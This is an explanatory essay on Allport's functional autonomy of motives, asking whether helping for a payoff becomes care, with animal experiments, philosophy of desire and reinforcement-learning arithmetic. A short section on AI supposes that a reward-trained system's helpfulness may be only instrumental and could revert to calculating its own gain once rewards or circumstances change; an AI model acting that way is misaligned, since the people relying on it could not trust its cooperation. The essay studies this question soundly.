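# Functional autonomy of motives: how helping for a payoff can become helping for its own sake, in people and in AI

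## Wanting something for itself and wanting it for what it brings

Functional autonomy of motives, a term from the American psychologist Gordon Allport, is the idea that a motive can outlast the need that first produced it. A person takes up an activity for its benefits, the benefits stop, and the person carries on, now apparently wanting the activity for itself. Psychologists who study helping have long argued over whether this happens, and so have philosophers who doubt that anyone is ever unselfish. People who train artificial intelligence with rewards now also want to know what a system ends up wanting after it has been rewarded for cooperating over a long period.

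One example will serve throughout. A woman moves to a street where she knows nobody. Her elderly neighbour minds her son on Thursdays and lends her his car, and in return she carries his shopping up two flights of stairs every Saturday. At first this is a trade, and she would call it one. After two years the neighbour sells the car and becomes too frail to look after a child, but she keeps carrying his shopping.

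### Desires, rewards and habits

An intrinsic desire is for something for its own sake, while an instrumental desire is for something only because the person believes it will lead to something else she wants. In the first month, the newcomer wanted her son to be safe on Thursdays for his own sake, and wanted to carry the shopping only because doing so secured his safety on those days. Writers on AI tend to say "terminal goal" or "terminal value" where philosophers say "intrinsic desire" or "ultimate desire". A person can also want the same thing both for its own sake and for what it brings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would otherwise lose sleep.

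Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, puts the distinction into arithmetic in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. An idealised planner gives each outcome a utility, which is a number for how much it wants that outcome. It then scores each action A by its expected utility:

EU(A) = sum over all outcomes O of P(O | A) × U(O)

Here P(O | A) is the probability of the outcome given the action. In Yudkowsky's example, a sister has pneumonia. She survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not. Her survival has utility 1 and her death 0, so the two actions score 0.9 and 0.3. The penicillin has no utility of its own. If it stopped working, both actions would score 0.3 and the planner would have no reason to give it. By the same reasoning, a newcomer who wanted only the favours should have stopped carrying the bags when the favours ended. Yudkowsky adds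 that human minds do not keep the two sorts of value nearly as separate, and probably do not record how each value arose.

Care is an intrinsic desire that another being fare well. The psychologist Daniel Batson uses much the same notion in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), where he defines altruistic motivation as motivation whose ultimate goal is to increase the other's welfare. Some desires only look like care from the outside. The newcomer might do the shopping because she wants to be a helpful person, or because she wants the neighbour to think well of her. She could want either of these for its own sake, but neither is a desire about how he fares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* also lists in-between cases that some philosophers find hard to classify, such as the desire that *she* be the one who relieves his difficulties.

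The other terms come from the study of learning. Reward is the signal that strengthens whatever behaviour came before it, and here the free Thursdays supplied it. The reward function sets how much reward each outcome gives. A free Thursday gives a lot, the loan of the car gives less, and carrying his bags upstairs on a wet Saturday gives none. A learned value is the newcomer's estimate, based on experience, of how much reward will follow from a situation or an act. Her policy is the rule she uses to choose what to do, such as "if it is Saturday and his bags are in the hall, take them up".

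*Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* (Gęsiarz and Crockett, 2015) applies this vocabulary to helping. The simplest learners it describes store one number for each act, raising it when the outcome is better than expected and lowering it when the outcome is worse. The number contains no information about why the act was rewarded.

A habit is an act that familiar cues set off whether or not the person or animal still wants its result. Experimenters detect habits in rats with a devaluation test. They train a rat to press a lever for sweetened water, then pair the water with a chemical that causes nausea, so that the rat no longer wants it. A rat with little training then stops pressing the lever, while a rat with a great deal of training keeps pressing it.

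### Four explanations of the help that goes on

The newcomer may still benefit from helping after the favours have stopped. Other people in the street have seen her with the bags, and a reputation for kindness is useful. Gęsiarz and Crockett review experiments in which people became much less willing to share money once nobody could know who had given it, and others in which five-year-olds shared more when the person watching could reward them. The payoff can also be emotional. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* retells a story about Abraham Lincoln, who supposedly broke off from arguing that everyone is self-interested to save some piglets from drowning, then explained that he would have had no peace of mind otherwise. If the newcomer carries the bags upstairs to avoid feeling guilty, her desire to help is still instrumental.

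She may also be helping out of habit. After about a hundred Saturdays over two years, the sight of the bags may send her upstairs before she has considered whether to go. But acting without thinking isn't enough to show that she is acting from habit. *Environmental control of social goals* points out that a cue can also work by bringing to mind an outcome the person wants, in which case the act is aimed at that outcome, however automatic it looks.

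Another explanation is that Saturdays still have the value that the favours gave them. The newcomer's estimate of Saturdays rose when they led to Thursdays, and it has not had time to fall. Psychologists use the term "extinction" for the fading of a learned response after its reward stops, and on this explanation she is partway through it. This is hard to distinguish from habit, because Gęsiarz and Crockett treat habits as products of stored values too. The difference is mainly in how readily the behaviour fades as unrewarded Saturdays accumulate. In 1964 the philosopher Michael Slote drew on the behaviourist psychology of the time to suggest that all learned kindness might work this way, and would die out if every basic reward behind it stopped.

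The remaining explanation is that she has come to care about him. In the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska's account, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire, caring combines several dispositions. A person who cares about someone acts for his welfare for its own sake, is glad when he does well and unhappy when he does badly, notices things that affect his welfare, and feels fear or relief accordingly. If the newcomer cares about him, she would wonder whether he is eating properly even on days when there are no bags to carry.

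### Three tests

We can't tell which of these is true by watching her on the stairs. In-Mind's *Altruism*, written by researchers who ran some of the main experiments on the question, compares the problem to one equation with two unknowns. The researchers change the situation so that helping is no longer the best way to get the suspected payoff, and see whether the person still helps. In the same way, if a student loses all interest in a subject once the grades are in, the student wanted the grade.

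The most direct change is to remove the payoff. Part of it went when the favours ended. To remove the rest, suppose the newcomer can leave the bags at the neighbour's door unseen, and no one will ever learn who brought them. If she was helping for her reputation, she should stop as soon as she understands this. If she is acting from habit or care, she will carry on. If she is acting on an old learned value, she will carry on for a while and then gradually stop.

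De Waal (2007), in *With a Little Help from a Friend*, describes such a study by Felix Warneken and colleagues at a chimpanzee sanctuary in Uganda. The chimpanzees passed a stick to a person who was straining to reach it, whether or not they got anything in return, and 18-month-old children did the same. De Waal worries that the chimpanzees may simply have learned to be nice to the species that feeds them, which is the learned-value explanation. Another of the experiments partly addresses this worry, because chimpanzees released a chain to let another chimpanzee into a room with food even though the helper got none of it.

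A helper can feel guilt or distress even when she is anonymous, so experimenters test for these motives by offering an easier way to get relief. If people help in order to end their own distress at seeing someone suffer, they should help less when they can easily walk away. In-Mind reports more than half a dozen experiments on this pattern. Participants who felt little empathic concern (feelings such as sympathy and compassion) helped less when escape was easy, but those who felt a lot of it still helped at a high rate.

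The newcomer's equivalent would be a back entrance that lets her avoid seeing the neighbour struggle. This tests her motive only if the easier option leaves him without help. If she instead pays for a delivery service that does the job better, her choice doesn't show whether she cares about him, because someone who did might do the same.

More than 30 experiments have tested altruism against one selfish payoff or another, and according to In-Mind, the results consistently favour altruism. That is a strong record, but Batson concedes that nobody can be sure of having thought of every alternative, so the conclusion is provisional. Because the researchers induced the concern during the experiments, the results are evidence about whether people care about others for their own sake, but much weaker evidence about whether such care can develop from helping for a payoff.

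Neither of these changes does much to distinguish care from habit. That requires a case where the familiar act no longer helps the neighbour but a new one would. Suppose a charity starts delivering his meals, so the food she carries up goes in the bin. His sight is also failing, and he needs someone to read him his hospital letters. She knows both facts, and nobody will thank her for reading the letters. If she cares about him, she will stop bringing food and read him the letters, whereas habit would keep her bringing food.

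A learned value should mostly lead her to keep carrying the neighbour's shopping, not to start reading him his letters, since reading letters has never earned her anything. But the value may have attached to his company and not to the shopping. Then she might well read the letters, because that also gets her into his flat, and we could tell the difference only by watching her over time.

People do not always pass this test. Gęsiarz and Crockett describe an experiment by Crumpler and Grossman in which the experimenter reduced their own gift to a charity by whatever the participant gave, so the charity always received $10 in total. Participants still gave away about 20 per cent of their money. Gęsiarz and Crockett compare this behaviour to that of the overtrained rat, but say that the comparison is speculative. Giving may instead feel good in itself, which would be a hidden payoff, and a single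 gift is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

The evidence on the other side comes from a study by Mark Sibicky and colleagues, which Batson cites. For half of the participants, helping would benefit the other person in the short term but risk harming them later. In that group, those who felt empathic concern helped less. This is hard to explain as habit or a taste for giving, but it is what one would expect if they wanted the other person to be all right.

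| Explanation | Remove the payoff | Offer a cheaper route to the payoff | Make the old act useless and a new act useful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden payoff | Help stops | She takes the cheaper route | She does whichever act still pays |
| Habit | Help goes on while the cues stay the same | Help goes on | Old act goes on, new act does not start |
| Learned value not yet faded | Help goes on, then dwindles | Help goes on until experience teaches her the cheaper route | Old act goes on, then dwindles; new act usually does not start |
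| Care | Help goes on | Help goes on | Old act stops, new act starts |

Each explanation in the table is probably partly true of a real newcomer, although the table presents them as rivals. If so, a test would reduce her help but not end it.

### Where a desire came from and what it is now

Even if she passes all three tests, a sceptic can object that she came to care only because two years of favours trained her to, so her kindness is really self-interest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a general version of this objection, that children learn to care about others through rewards and punishments and so only ever care as a means to something else. Its main reply is the evidence that children as young as 14 months help people spontaneously, which is very early to have learned that helping brings rewards.

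The objection's more basic mistake is to treat the cause of a desire as its content. The desire for water may exist only because it helped our ancestors pass on their genes, but it is still a desire for water. William James illustrated this with a steamship, which burns coal all the way across the ocean even though burning coal is not the purpose of the voyage. De Waal uses the phrase "motivational autonomy" for the same separation between cause and content in animals, which, as far as anyone knows, mate without having offspring in mind. But the separation he describes arises through evolution, so it does not show that one can arise within a single lifetime, as Allport's theory requires.

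Whether a means can become an end depends on how one defines an instrumental desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on altruism counts a desire as instrumental if reasoning about means and ends "produced or sustained" it. Read strictly, "produced" would make functional autonomy impossible by definition for any desire that began as a means, since later events can't change how it began. The entry also says that a person has an instrumental desire because she *thinks* satisfying it will lead to something else she wants. This describes why she has the desire now, which can change. The question only makes sense on this present-tense reading.

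Some philosophers do give weight to a desire's origins. The entry reports Piccinini and Schulz's (2019) view that a desire for another's welfare has an egoistic taint if reward learning produced it, since the person has the desire only because it benefited them. They still count it as altruism, but call it "non-classical". So even on their account, the newcomer may now want the neighbour's welfare as an end. Her history remains a useful clue, because a desire built by rewards may continue to depend on them. But whether hers does is a fact about her present desire, and the tests give direct evidence of it.

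### The same case with an AI in it

Developers shape AI systems partly by rewarding some behaviours and not others, and at least one developer hopes this process will produce care. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character the company wants its model Claude to have, names "genuine care and ethical motivation" as an aim. A system that has earned reward for cooperating throughout its training is in roughly the same position as the newcomer after two years of Thursdays. Its helpfulness could come from care, or from several other causes that would lead it to behave differently from a system that cared once the rewards or the circumstances changed.

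Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, doubts that rewarded cooperation can become care in such a system. In *niceness is unnatural* (2022), he argues that kindness served a particular function for our ancestors, and that there are many ways to serve that function without being kind.

If care did arise, it would also have to last. Soares expects that an AI which begins to notice and resolve conflicts among its own aims would probably lose the traits its makers had hoped for, and *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?* (2025), from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also lists reflection among the reasons for pessimism. Reflection can have a similar effect on people. The newcomer might work out how much effort her Saturdays take, remember that she only took them on for the sake of the Thursdays, and stop. An AI could likewise come to care about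 helping and later go back to calculating what it gains.

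## Allport's view that motives outgrow the needs that produced them

Allport named functional autonomy in 1937, but John Stuart Mill had described much the same change in *Utilitarianism* in 1863. His example was money. If coins bought nothing, people would want them no more than "any heap of glittering pebbles". People first want money for what it buys. Because they need it for so many things, they come to associate it with all their satisfactions, and some end up wanting to own it more than to spend it. Mill noticed that this wish can keep growing while the wants that money used to serve fall away. He thought virtue could develop the same way. People first behave well to gain pleasure and especially to avoid pain, and some come to love good conduct for itself.

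Mill held that happiness is the only thing anyone wants as an end. A miser, who wants money for its own sake, looks like a counterexample. Mill answered that the miser's money has stopped being a means to happiness and become a part of it. The philosopher G. E. Moore, in the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), objected that Mill had plainly contradicted himself, because if people want money for itself, then happiness isn't the only thing they want.

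Mill defended the doctrine by treating wanting something for itself and finding the thought of it pleasant as the same fact. This saves the doctrine but leaves it unable to distinguish care from self-interest. If care for her neighbour is why the newcomer still carries his shopping after his favours have stopped, Mill would say she is pursuing part of her own happiness. He would have to say much the same if she only wanted a warm feeling.

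The British psychologist William McDougall thought the desire came first and the pleasure depended on it. In *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, he held that when people try to relieve someone's suffering, the pleasure of succeeding is mostly a by-product. On his view, the newcomer is glad that the neighbour has eaten because she wanted him to eat. On Mill's view, she would stop wanting him to eat if his eating no longer pleased her and his going hungry no longer pained her.

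She might still climb the stairs out of habit, though, which Mill thought could take over from desire. "Will is the child of desire", he wrote, and it leaves its parent's dominion "only to come under that of habit". He recommended forming the habit of doing right, since nobody can rely on a person whose good conduct depends on how it feels that day. So Mill recognised that someone can come to love what used to be a means, and can also keep doing a thing out of habit after they stop liking it. Keeping these two changes apart makes Allport's evidence easier to judge.

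Allport took the idea more directly from the American psychologist Robert Woodworth. In *Dynamic Psychology*, Woodworth (1918) distinguished mechanisms, the ways people do things, from drives, which make them do those things. A baseball pitcher's way of aiming is a mechanism, and whatever makes him try harder against one batter than another is a drive. Woodworth argued that the distinction isn't absolute, because a drive is a mechanism that is already active and is setting off others. When a hunting dog loses the trail, no outside stimulus keeps it searching, so its readiness to catch the prey must be driving the search. But any mechanism might become a drive, including one that began as a means to something else. For example, a man goes into a line of business for the money, gets good at it, and becomes interested in its problems for their own sake.

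### "Historical, not functional"

Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, used this idea to challenge most of the psychology of his day. McDougall traced all striving to a few inborn instincts, and attributed a collector's passion for bric-a-brac, an old philanthropist's kindness and a mother's devotion to the parental instinct. Freud and his followers traced a vast range of interests to the sexual instinct. The behaviourists, who explained conduct by stimulus and response, thought that everything else came to motivate people through association with bodily needs such as hunger. All of these theorists believed that the original need still powered the adult's conduct, but Allport thought it usually no longer did. He accepted that every adult motive has a history going back to infancy, but he called the remaining bond "historical, not functional", like that between a grown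 tree and the seed that no longer feeds it.

If the original need disappeared, Allport would expect the motive to survive, while his opponents would expect it to weaken. His arguments for this vary in strength. He noted that theorists disagreed widely about what the basic motives were, but that doesn't show that there are none. He also noted that psychoanalysts often uncover the origin of a phobia without curing it. The writer W. E. Leonard traced his own phobia to a childhood fright from a locomotive and got no relief. His case fits a fear that no longer depends on its origin, but it also fits a fear whose source is still active, since finding a cause does not remove it.

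Allport had a better argument against the behaviourists. They might say that an angler in the city suddenly wants to fish because the weather is warm and breezy, as it always was when he fished. Allport replied that this makes people's interests depend on whatever stimuli happen to come along, whereas people actually seek out what suits their interests. He cited findings that people with strong artistic interests notice and remember more items about art when they scan a newspaper. These findings show that an interest is directing behaviour now, but not what keeps the interest going.

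### Sailors, workmen and rats

Most of Allport's examples are everyday stories. A sailor goes to sea to earn a living, becomes a wealthy banker, and still craves the sea. This is clearly a desire rather than a habit, because he feels it in the city, far from the sights that would set off an old routine, and he would have to go out of his way to satisfy it. It is much less clear that the need for wages produced the desire. Allport says only that the sailor *may* have come to love the sea while earning his living. He may equally have liked it from his first voyage, in which case the job only exposed him to something he was going to like anyway, and no means turned into an end. The same doubt applies to Allport's student who takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour and ends up absorbed in the subject for life.

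Allport's good workman does careful work even when shoddy work would pay better. He is a better example than the sailor because his standards cost him money. He may want the work to be good for its own sake, or he may dislike the feeling of having botched a job, or he may be careful out of habit. Suppose someone offered him a new tool that made better joints but required unfamiliar movements. He would learn to use it if he wanted good joints, but he would probably keep using his old one if he was acting from habit.

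The animal experiments provide firmer data, but they show little that looks like wanting. W. C. Olson put collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, on rats' ears, and again four days later. A month after the experiment began, he found no trace of irritation under a microscope, but the rats were still scratching a great deal. Nothing suggests that they had come to like scratching or would have worked for the chance to do it.

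In another study, J. D. Dodson's rats learned a task when hungry and often kept performing it after eating their fill. This resembles a devaluation test, because a full rat has little use for food, and experimenters would now suspect a habit. The psychologist David McClelland later interpreted such cases as merely slow extinction. H. C. Gilhousen found that rats trained on a long, difficult path to a goal kept using it for a time even after learning a short one. Rats that wanted only to reach the goal would have taken the short path, but it seems unlikely that they had come to like the long one.

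Allport also cites industrial research in which workers sped up for a special incentive and kept up the pace after it ended. He lists this as a modest example of a skill turning into an interest, but then describes it as a habit. The workers may have become more skilled, or they may have expected trouble if their output fell. Either would explain the pace even if nobody wanted to work fast for its own sake. The cases that best show behavior persisting are therefore the ones with the least evidence of desire. The sailor clearly has a desire, but nobody recorded how he got it.

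### The reluctant mother

Allport's main example of helping is a mother who did not want her child. She dreads the drudgery and is indifferent to the baby, or even hates it. She looks after it because she fears the law and her neighbours' criticism, because she is used to doing any job well, and perhaps because she hopes the child will support her in old age. These motives keep her caring for the child until "through the practice of devotion her burden becomes a joy".

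Allport then removes the original reasons. The child grows up incompetent or criminal and drains his mother's money and strength, so he will not support her in old age. The law no longer holds her responsible for him, and the neighbours now criticise her for indulging him. She still stands by him, though she takes no pride in him.

This case removes the payoffs more thoroughly than the newcomer's, where the neighbour merely ran out of favours to give. Habit alone is also a poor explanation, because a routine of feeding and washing a baby would not lead her to stand by a grown man in trouble with the law, which calls for quite different acts.

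The rival explanation that is harder to rule out is that the mother was always going to love the child once she had spent enough time with him. McDougall could say that she had a parental instinct all along and that fear of the neighbours kept her near the baby until it took hold. Even Woodworth's account gives this explanation some support. He thought that children naturally arouse protectiveness and amusement in adults, that a parent's own child also arouses pride and a sense of possession, and that these feelings combine into a lasting attitude. If something like this happened, the neighbours and the law brought her into contact with the child, as wages brought the sailor into contact with the sea.

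If the mother's love grew out of the practice of devotion, as Allport believed, then two years of carrying shopping for the frail old man next door might lead the newcomer to care about him in a similar way. But the mother's case is weak evidence for this if her love grew out of a response that evolved for infants.

Some payoffs may also remain. The son may still show his mother affection, and she might feel unbearable guilt if she abandoned him, or might hate to think of herself as a bad mother. The neighbours' complaint that she indulges him doesn't show whether she helps for his sake or her own. If she keeps giving him money that she knows will harm him, she is behaving more like someone relieving her own guilt than like the concerned participants in Sibicky's experiment, who held back when their help might do harm later. But a loving parent can misjudge what is good for a child.

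Allport also based the mother on what he took to be common knowledge about "many young mothers", rather than on a study of a real person. He says nothing about those who did the same work for the same reasons and never came to love the child, so we can't tell how often practice has this effect or whether practice causes it. Psychologists have since run controlled experiments on rewarded helping, which address this more directly.

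Even when practice produces a new desire, it need not be a desire that comes from caring about other people. Another of Allport's examples is a hostess who is paid to smile, grows fond of a role she once found annoying, and is unhappy when she loses it. She now wants to be a hostess, but she might be just as happy with different guests and might not wonder how any of them were after they went home. The mother's attachment seems different because it is to one particular son and has outlasted most of the work of raising him.

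Allport thought that such changes refuted egoism, the view that everyone ultimately acts from self-interest. He argued that children start out completely selfish and would stay that way unless their motives really changed. But Höger (2012), in *Gordon W. Allport*, notes that research on small children has clearly refuted Allport's picture of the two-year-old as an unsocialised terror. This removes one reason for believing in functional autonomy. If toddlers already help people spontaneously, some adult care may have grown from early care without ever having been a means to anything.

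### Why walking does not become a passion

In *Motives in the Light of Recent Discussion* (1920), McDougall had objected to Woodworth's theory. According to Allport, he asked why habits and skills don't gain driving force as people perfect them, if mechanisms can turn into drives. Adults have practised walking, speaking and dressing for decades, yet they mostly walk to get somewhere, and few get dressed because they enjoy it.

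Allport conceded that the objection applied to Woodworth's wording. He answered that only unfinished skills and interests drive behaviour. A toddler learning to walk walks for the sake of walking, and a new driver is eager to master the car. Once the skill is automatic, people use it for other purposes. He compared the learner to someone interrupted partway through a task. In experiments by Maria Ovsiankina, people returned to interrupted tasks even against considerable opposition. He thought lasting interests keep their force because nobody ever completes them. A scientist always has another problem to solve, and nobody perfects art, religion or love.

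Allport presented this as a correction, but Woodworth had already said much the same in 1918. In his account, a mechanism acts as a drive after it becomes effective and before it becomes fully automatic. A businessman, for example, stays interested in his work only until it becomes routine.

The reply also rules out some of Allport's evidence. If automatic acts have no driving force of their own, then neither a rat repeating a well-learned task nor a worker keeping up a familiar pace is an example of a new motive. The interrupted tasks still count as evidence, because the want to finish them does seem to arise from the activity itself. But this want disappears once the person finishes the task, so it is a weak model for a devotion that lasts thirty years.

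The newcomer perfected the skill of carrying bags up two flights of stairs within a few weeks, so by Allport's rule it should no longer motivate her. But she can never finish looking after the neighbour, because he will need food again next week and his sight is getting worse. So if her helping has become autonomous, her motive should now be care for how he is doing, rather than an interest in carrying the bags.

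But the helper may have unfinished business besides her neighbour's welfare. She might be trying to become a better helper, or she might enjoy the practical problems that his frailty creates, as Woodworth's businessman enjoys the problems of his trade. A nurse who loves difficult cases can lose interest in a patient as soon as the case becomes simple. Being unfinished also isn't enough to make a task lovable, since few people come to love laundry even though it never ends.

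An unfinished task is also a flawed model for care. Allport describes motives as tensions that drive a person towards a goal and subside when it is reached. But someone who cared about the neighbour would be glad if he had a good month, and would still care how the next one went. Höger considers the language of tensions and energies outdated and prefers to describe motives by the states a person aims at. This reduces the problem, because the newcomer can keep wanting the neighbour to be all right even while he is.

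### Perseverative and propriate autonomy

Allport divided functional autonomy into two kinds in his 1961 book *Pattern and Growth in Personality*. Connelly (1973) sets out the division and the long argument behind it in *The Role of Self-Experience in Personality Theory*. Perseverative autonomy is the kind in which an activity that began for one reason keeps itself going, at least for a time. Allport included the rat experiments, addictions and routines in this kind. Höger gives the example of brushing one's teeth, which children usually start because their parents insist and which eventually becomes a need of its own.

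Propriate autonomy concerns the interests, sentiments and values that a person considers central to who they are. Allport adopted the word "proprium" for the self as a person knows and feels it. Höger retells Allport's example of a son who takes over his father's firm without much enthusiasm, grows into the work, and eventually makes the firm a large part of his life. Such motives shape what a person notices, remembers and thinks about, whereas a perseverative routine mostly repeats itself.

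The division partly fixes a problem created by the reply to McDougall, because Allport no longer had to treat a scratching rat and a devoted mother as the same phenomenon. In the terms used for the newcomer, perseverative autonomy covers habit and learned value that has not yet faded, while an intrinsic desire would have to be propriate. The boundary is unclear, though, because Allport counted routines as perseverative but also listed habits among the things that are not functionally autonomous, along with reflexes, biological drives and childhood fixations.

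A "propriate" motive need not be a caring one either, since the newcomer might hold dear a picture of herself as a helpful person. Allport offered a more useful criterion. He admitted that no simple test separates autonomous motives from others, but proposed that a motive is autonomous to the extent that it seeks new goals. If the newcomer starts reading the neighbour his hospital letters, which never earned her anything, her motive meets this criterion. But a helper who wants to feel kind might also read the letters, so the criterion is better at ruling out habit than at establishing care.

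None of this explains how the change happens. In a 1940 critique that began a 27-year debate with Allport, the philosopher Peter Bertocci asked why not all old mechanisms become self-sufficient drives. His question resembles McDougall's but is broader, because even most unfinished activities never become anyone's passion. A theory that explained the change would identify which ones do and under what conditions. Without that, "functional autonomy" is only a label for a motive that has outlived its origin, and it gives a sceptic no reason to believe that this happens.

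Allport answered that motives may be independent of their origins but never of the self, or ego. This suggests that a motive lasts if it becomes part of the self. But he also said that the self is a system of interdependent motives and that new motives reshape it. Connelly objects that this is circular, since in Allport's account the self holds the motives together but is also made up of them. Allport's answer also doesn't let us predict which of the newcomer's activities will become part of her. Her son's Thursdays, the borrowed car and the Saturday shopping all belonged to the same arrangement.

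Allport eventually explained the change by saying that people are purposive by nature and that functional autonomy is central to this, which only restates the claim. He also admitted that nobody would understand the change clearly without knowing more about the nervous system. He and Woodworth had described a real pattern in people's lives before anyone could explain it, which is respectable enough in a young science. But without an explanation, the reluctant mother's story only illustrates what might happen, and we can't use it to work out whether the same would happen to the newcomer.

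Allport fell back on placing the burden of proof on the doubter. He thought it more reasonable to take a motive at face value unless someone could show that an instinct or a childhood fixation still sustained it. If a newcomer says she carries the shopping because she is fond of the old man, her word is enough unless someone can show otherwise. This rule works well against a psychoanalyst who has no particular evidence for another motive, but less well against a learning theorist, who can predict that her helping will fade as the unrewarded Saturdays add up and then test that prediction. Psychologists have since largely stopped using Allport's term. An article from the Association for Psychological Science suggests that it may have disappeared because the theories he aimed it at, Freud's and the stimulus–response account, had also lost their influence.

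## The view that learned value depends on the reward behind it

A learning theorist can accept everything Allport reported and still deny that any motive changed. On this view, an activity that regularly brings a reward takes on some of the reward's value, as a banknote does from the goods it buys. When the reward stops, a person may continue the activity for a while and seem to be working for nothing. But the activity's value still depends on the reward, so each unrewarded repetition reduces it, a process called extinction. McClelland made this case against Allport in a 1942 paper that called functional autonomy "an extinction phenomenon". If he was right, Allport observed his rats and workmen partway through extinction and mistook their slowly fading habits for independent motives.

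This view does better than Allport's on the question Bertocci raised, because it lets us predict which old means will continue to motivate (those that reliably led to a reward) and roughly for how long.

### Poker chips that bought grapes

A conditioned reinforcer is something that has come to reward behaviour because it was paired with an earlier reward. Money is the everyday example, and John Wolfe of Yale created a version of it for chimpanzees in work published in 1936. *Payday for Primates* (Natural History, 1947) describes how six young chimpanzees learned to put poker chips into a slot machine that dropped one grape per chip. Brass slugs also fitted the slot but produced no grapes. At first the chimpanzees found the chips duller than toys, and they grabbed both chips and slugs when Wolfe threw them on the floor. Within days, three females who shared a cage were stealing white chips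 from one another and leaving the slugs on the floor.

Wolfe then made the animals earn their chips by lifting a weighted handle. They worked as readily for chips as for grapes, and refused to work for slugs. Moos, a six-year-old male, once lifted an eighteen-pound handle for 185 chips in ten minutes, brushing each chip to the floor to get back to the handle. He would do this even when he couldn't spend anything until the next day, so an observer might have thought he wanted the chips for their own sake, like Mill's miser.

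But Moos, unlike a miser, worked less for chips when he already had plenty. When Wolfe gave him 30 before he started, he lifted the handle thirteen times, whereas with none he almost always managed at least 100. Tiredness can't explain the difference, since he received the 30 chips before doing any work. The animals' choice of chip also depended on what they needed. After Wolfe introduced red chips that bought water, thirsty chimpanzees chose these over the chips that bought grapes.

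Chimpanzees could also exchange chips for rewards other than food. A yellow chip earned a ride back to the living quarters, and one day a chimpanzee named Bula heard her closest friend crying there. She put a yellow chip in the slot by the door and ran to the experimenter with her arms out. She may have wanted to comfort her friend or only to be with her, but either way the chip was a means of getting there. The theory that learned value depends on the reward behind it therefore does not imply that everyone is selfish, because a means can also get its value from care for someone else. The theory claims only that the means never becomes an end in itself.

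Brosnan and de Waal (2005) cite Wolfe, along with a 1937 study by John Cowles, as evidence that chimpanzees respond to a token much as they do to the food it buys. Cowles used tokens as the incentive for learning, so the value they had gained from food could support acts that had never earned the animals anything before. Keller and Schoenfeld's 1950 textbook, *Principles of Psychology*, states the general principle that a conditioned reinforcer can strengthen a new and unrelated response, even when the animal now has a different need. The reinforcer loses this power if it keeps following a response and no basic reward ever arrives.

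This makes borrowed value a more serious alternative explanation to care than habit is. Suppose the neighbour usually smiled at the newcomer just before offering to look after her son on Thursday. His smile could now reward her for reading his hospital letters to him, even though reading letters never earned her a free afternoon. She would be starting a new kind of help, as a caring person would, but doing it for the smile.

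Trader, a capuchin monkey described in Natural History's article, evidently expected to gain something by trading, though some of his trades seem to support Allport. He had learned at the San Diego zoo to swap bits of rubbish for visitors' peanuts, and a psychologist bought him and taught him to use coloured chips. Trader sometimes handed over green chips, which bought bread that he wouldn't eat, and yellow ones, which bought nothing. The article jokes that he liked making a deal for its own sake. But when the psychologist accepted one offering after another without paying, Trader screamed and beat the rug with his heels. He also tended to offer the worthless chips just after a large helping of his favourite food, when he had little to lose by it. The article gives no counts, and a single monkey's occasional yellow chip is weak evidence.

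### A rule for borrowed value

The simplest estimate of what an act is worth is the average reward it has brought so far. A learner can maintain that average without remembering each reward. If A is the average of all the rewards before the latest one, r is the latest, and n is the number of rewards including it, the new average is

A + (1/n)(r − A)

The estimate moves towards the latest reward by a fraction, 1/n, of the gap between them. This fraction shrinks as experience accumulates, so after a hundred Saturdays one more makes hardly any difference. That is sensible if the world never changes. Where neighbours sell their cars and fall ill, a learner does better to give recent events more weight, which it can do by keeping the fraction fixed. If V is the estimate and a is the fixed fraction, the rule is

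V becomes V + a(r − V)

The term r − V is the prediction error, the difference between the reward that came and the reward the learner expected.

Suppose a is 0.2, a favour is worth 10, and the newcomer starts with no expectations, so V is 0. The first favour raises V to 2, the second to 3.6 and the third to about 4.9. Each favour closes a fifth of the remaining gap between V and 10, so after ten rewarded acts V is 10 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 8.9. When the favours stop, r is 0 and each trip removes a fifth of the remaining value. Ten unrewarded trips would bring V down to 8.9 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 1.0. If the effort of climbing the stairs is equivalent to 3, she makes five unrewarded trips and then gives up. To someone who saw only those five trips, her helping would look functionally autonomous.

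The arithmetic also implies that a two-year arrangement leaves her barely more attached than a ten-week one, which is less convenient for the learning theorist. After 100 rewarded Saturdays V is 10.0, compared with 8.9 after ten, and ten unrewarded ones still bring it down to about 1.1. Real animals that earned a reward only some of the time usually keep responding longer after it stops than those that earned it every time, which the simple rule doesn't predict. This helps McClelland's side, since favours between neighbours tend to be irregular.

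Value fades with unrewarded experience, not with time alone. If the newcomer spent a year abroad after her tenth favour, V would still be 8.9 when she got home. If a learner's learning were switched off, so that a was 0, its V would stay at 8.9 through any number of unrewarded trips. It would behave like someone with a lifelong devotion, but only because its V was never corrected. This doesn't describe people, who go on learning, but it does matter for AI systems whose developers stop their learning when training ends.

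### How value travels back along a chain

The simple rule treats the shopping and the favour as a single event. In fact the newcomer carries the bags on Saturday, the neighbour thanks her at his door, and the free afternoon comes the following Thursday. Temporal-difference learning deals with such chains by letting each situation borrow value from the one after it:

V(s) becomes V(s) + a[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

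Here s is the situation she is leaving, s′ is the one she arrives in, and r is any reward she gets on the way. The number γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. The learner uses the estimated value of the next situation in place of the final reward, so it no longer has to wait for that reward before correcting its estimate.

With a at 0.2 again, and γ at 1 to keep the sums easy, the free Thursday raises the value of the neighbour's thanks to 2 in the first week. The bags in the hall stay at 0, because his thanks were still worth nothing when she reached his door. In the second week the bags rise to 0.4 and the thanks to 3.6. After ten weeks the thanks are worth 8.9 and the bags 6.2. His thanks are now a conditioned reinforcer, since they raise the value of whatever leads to them.

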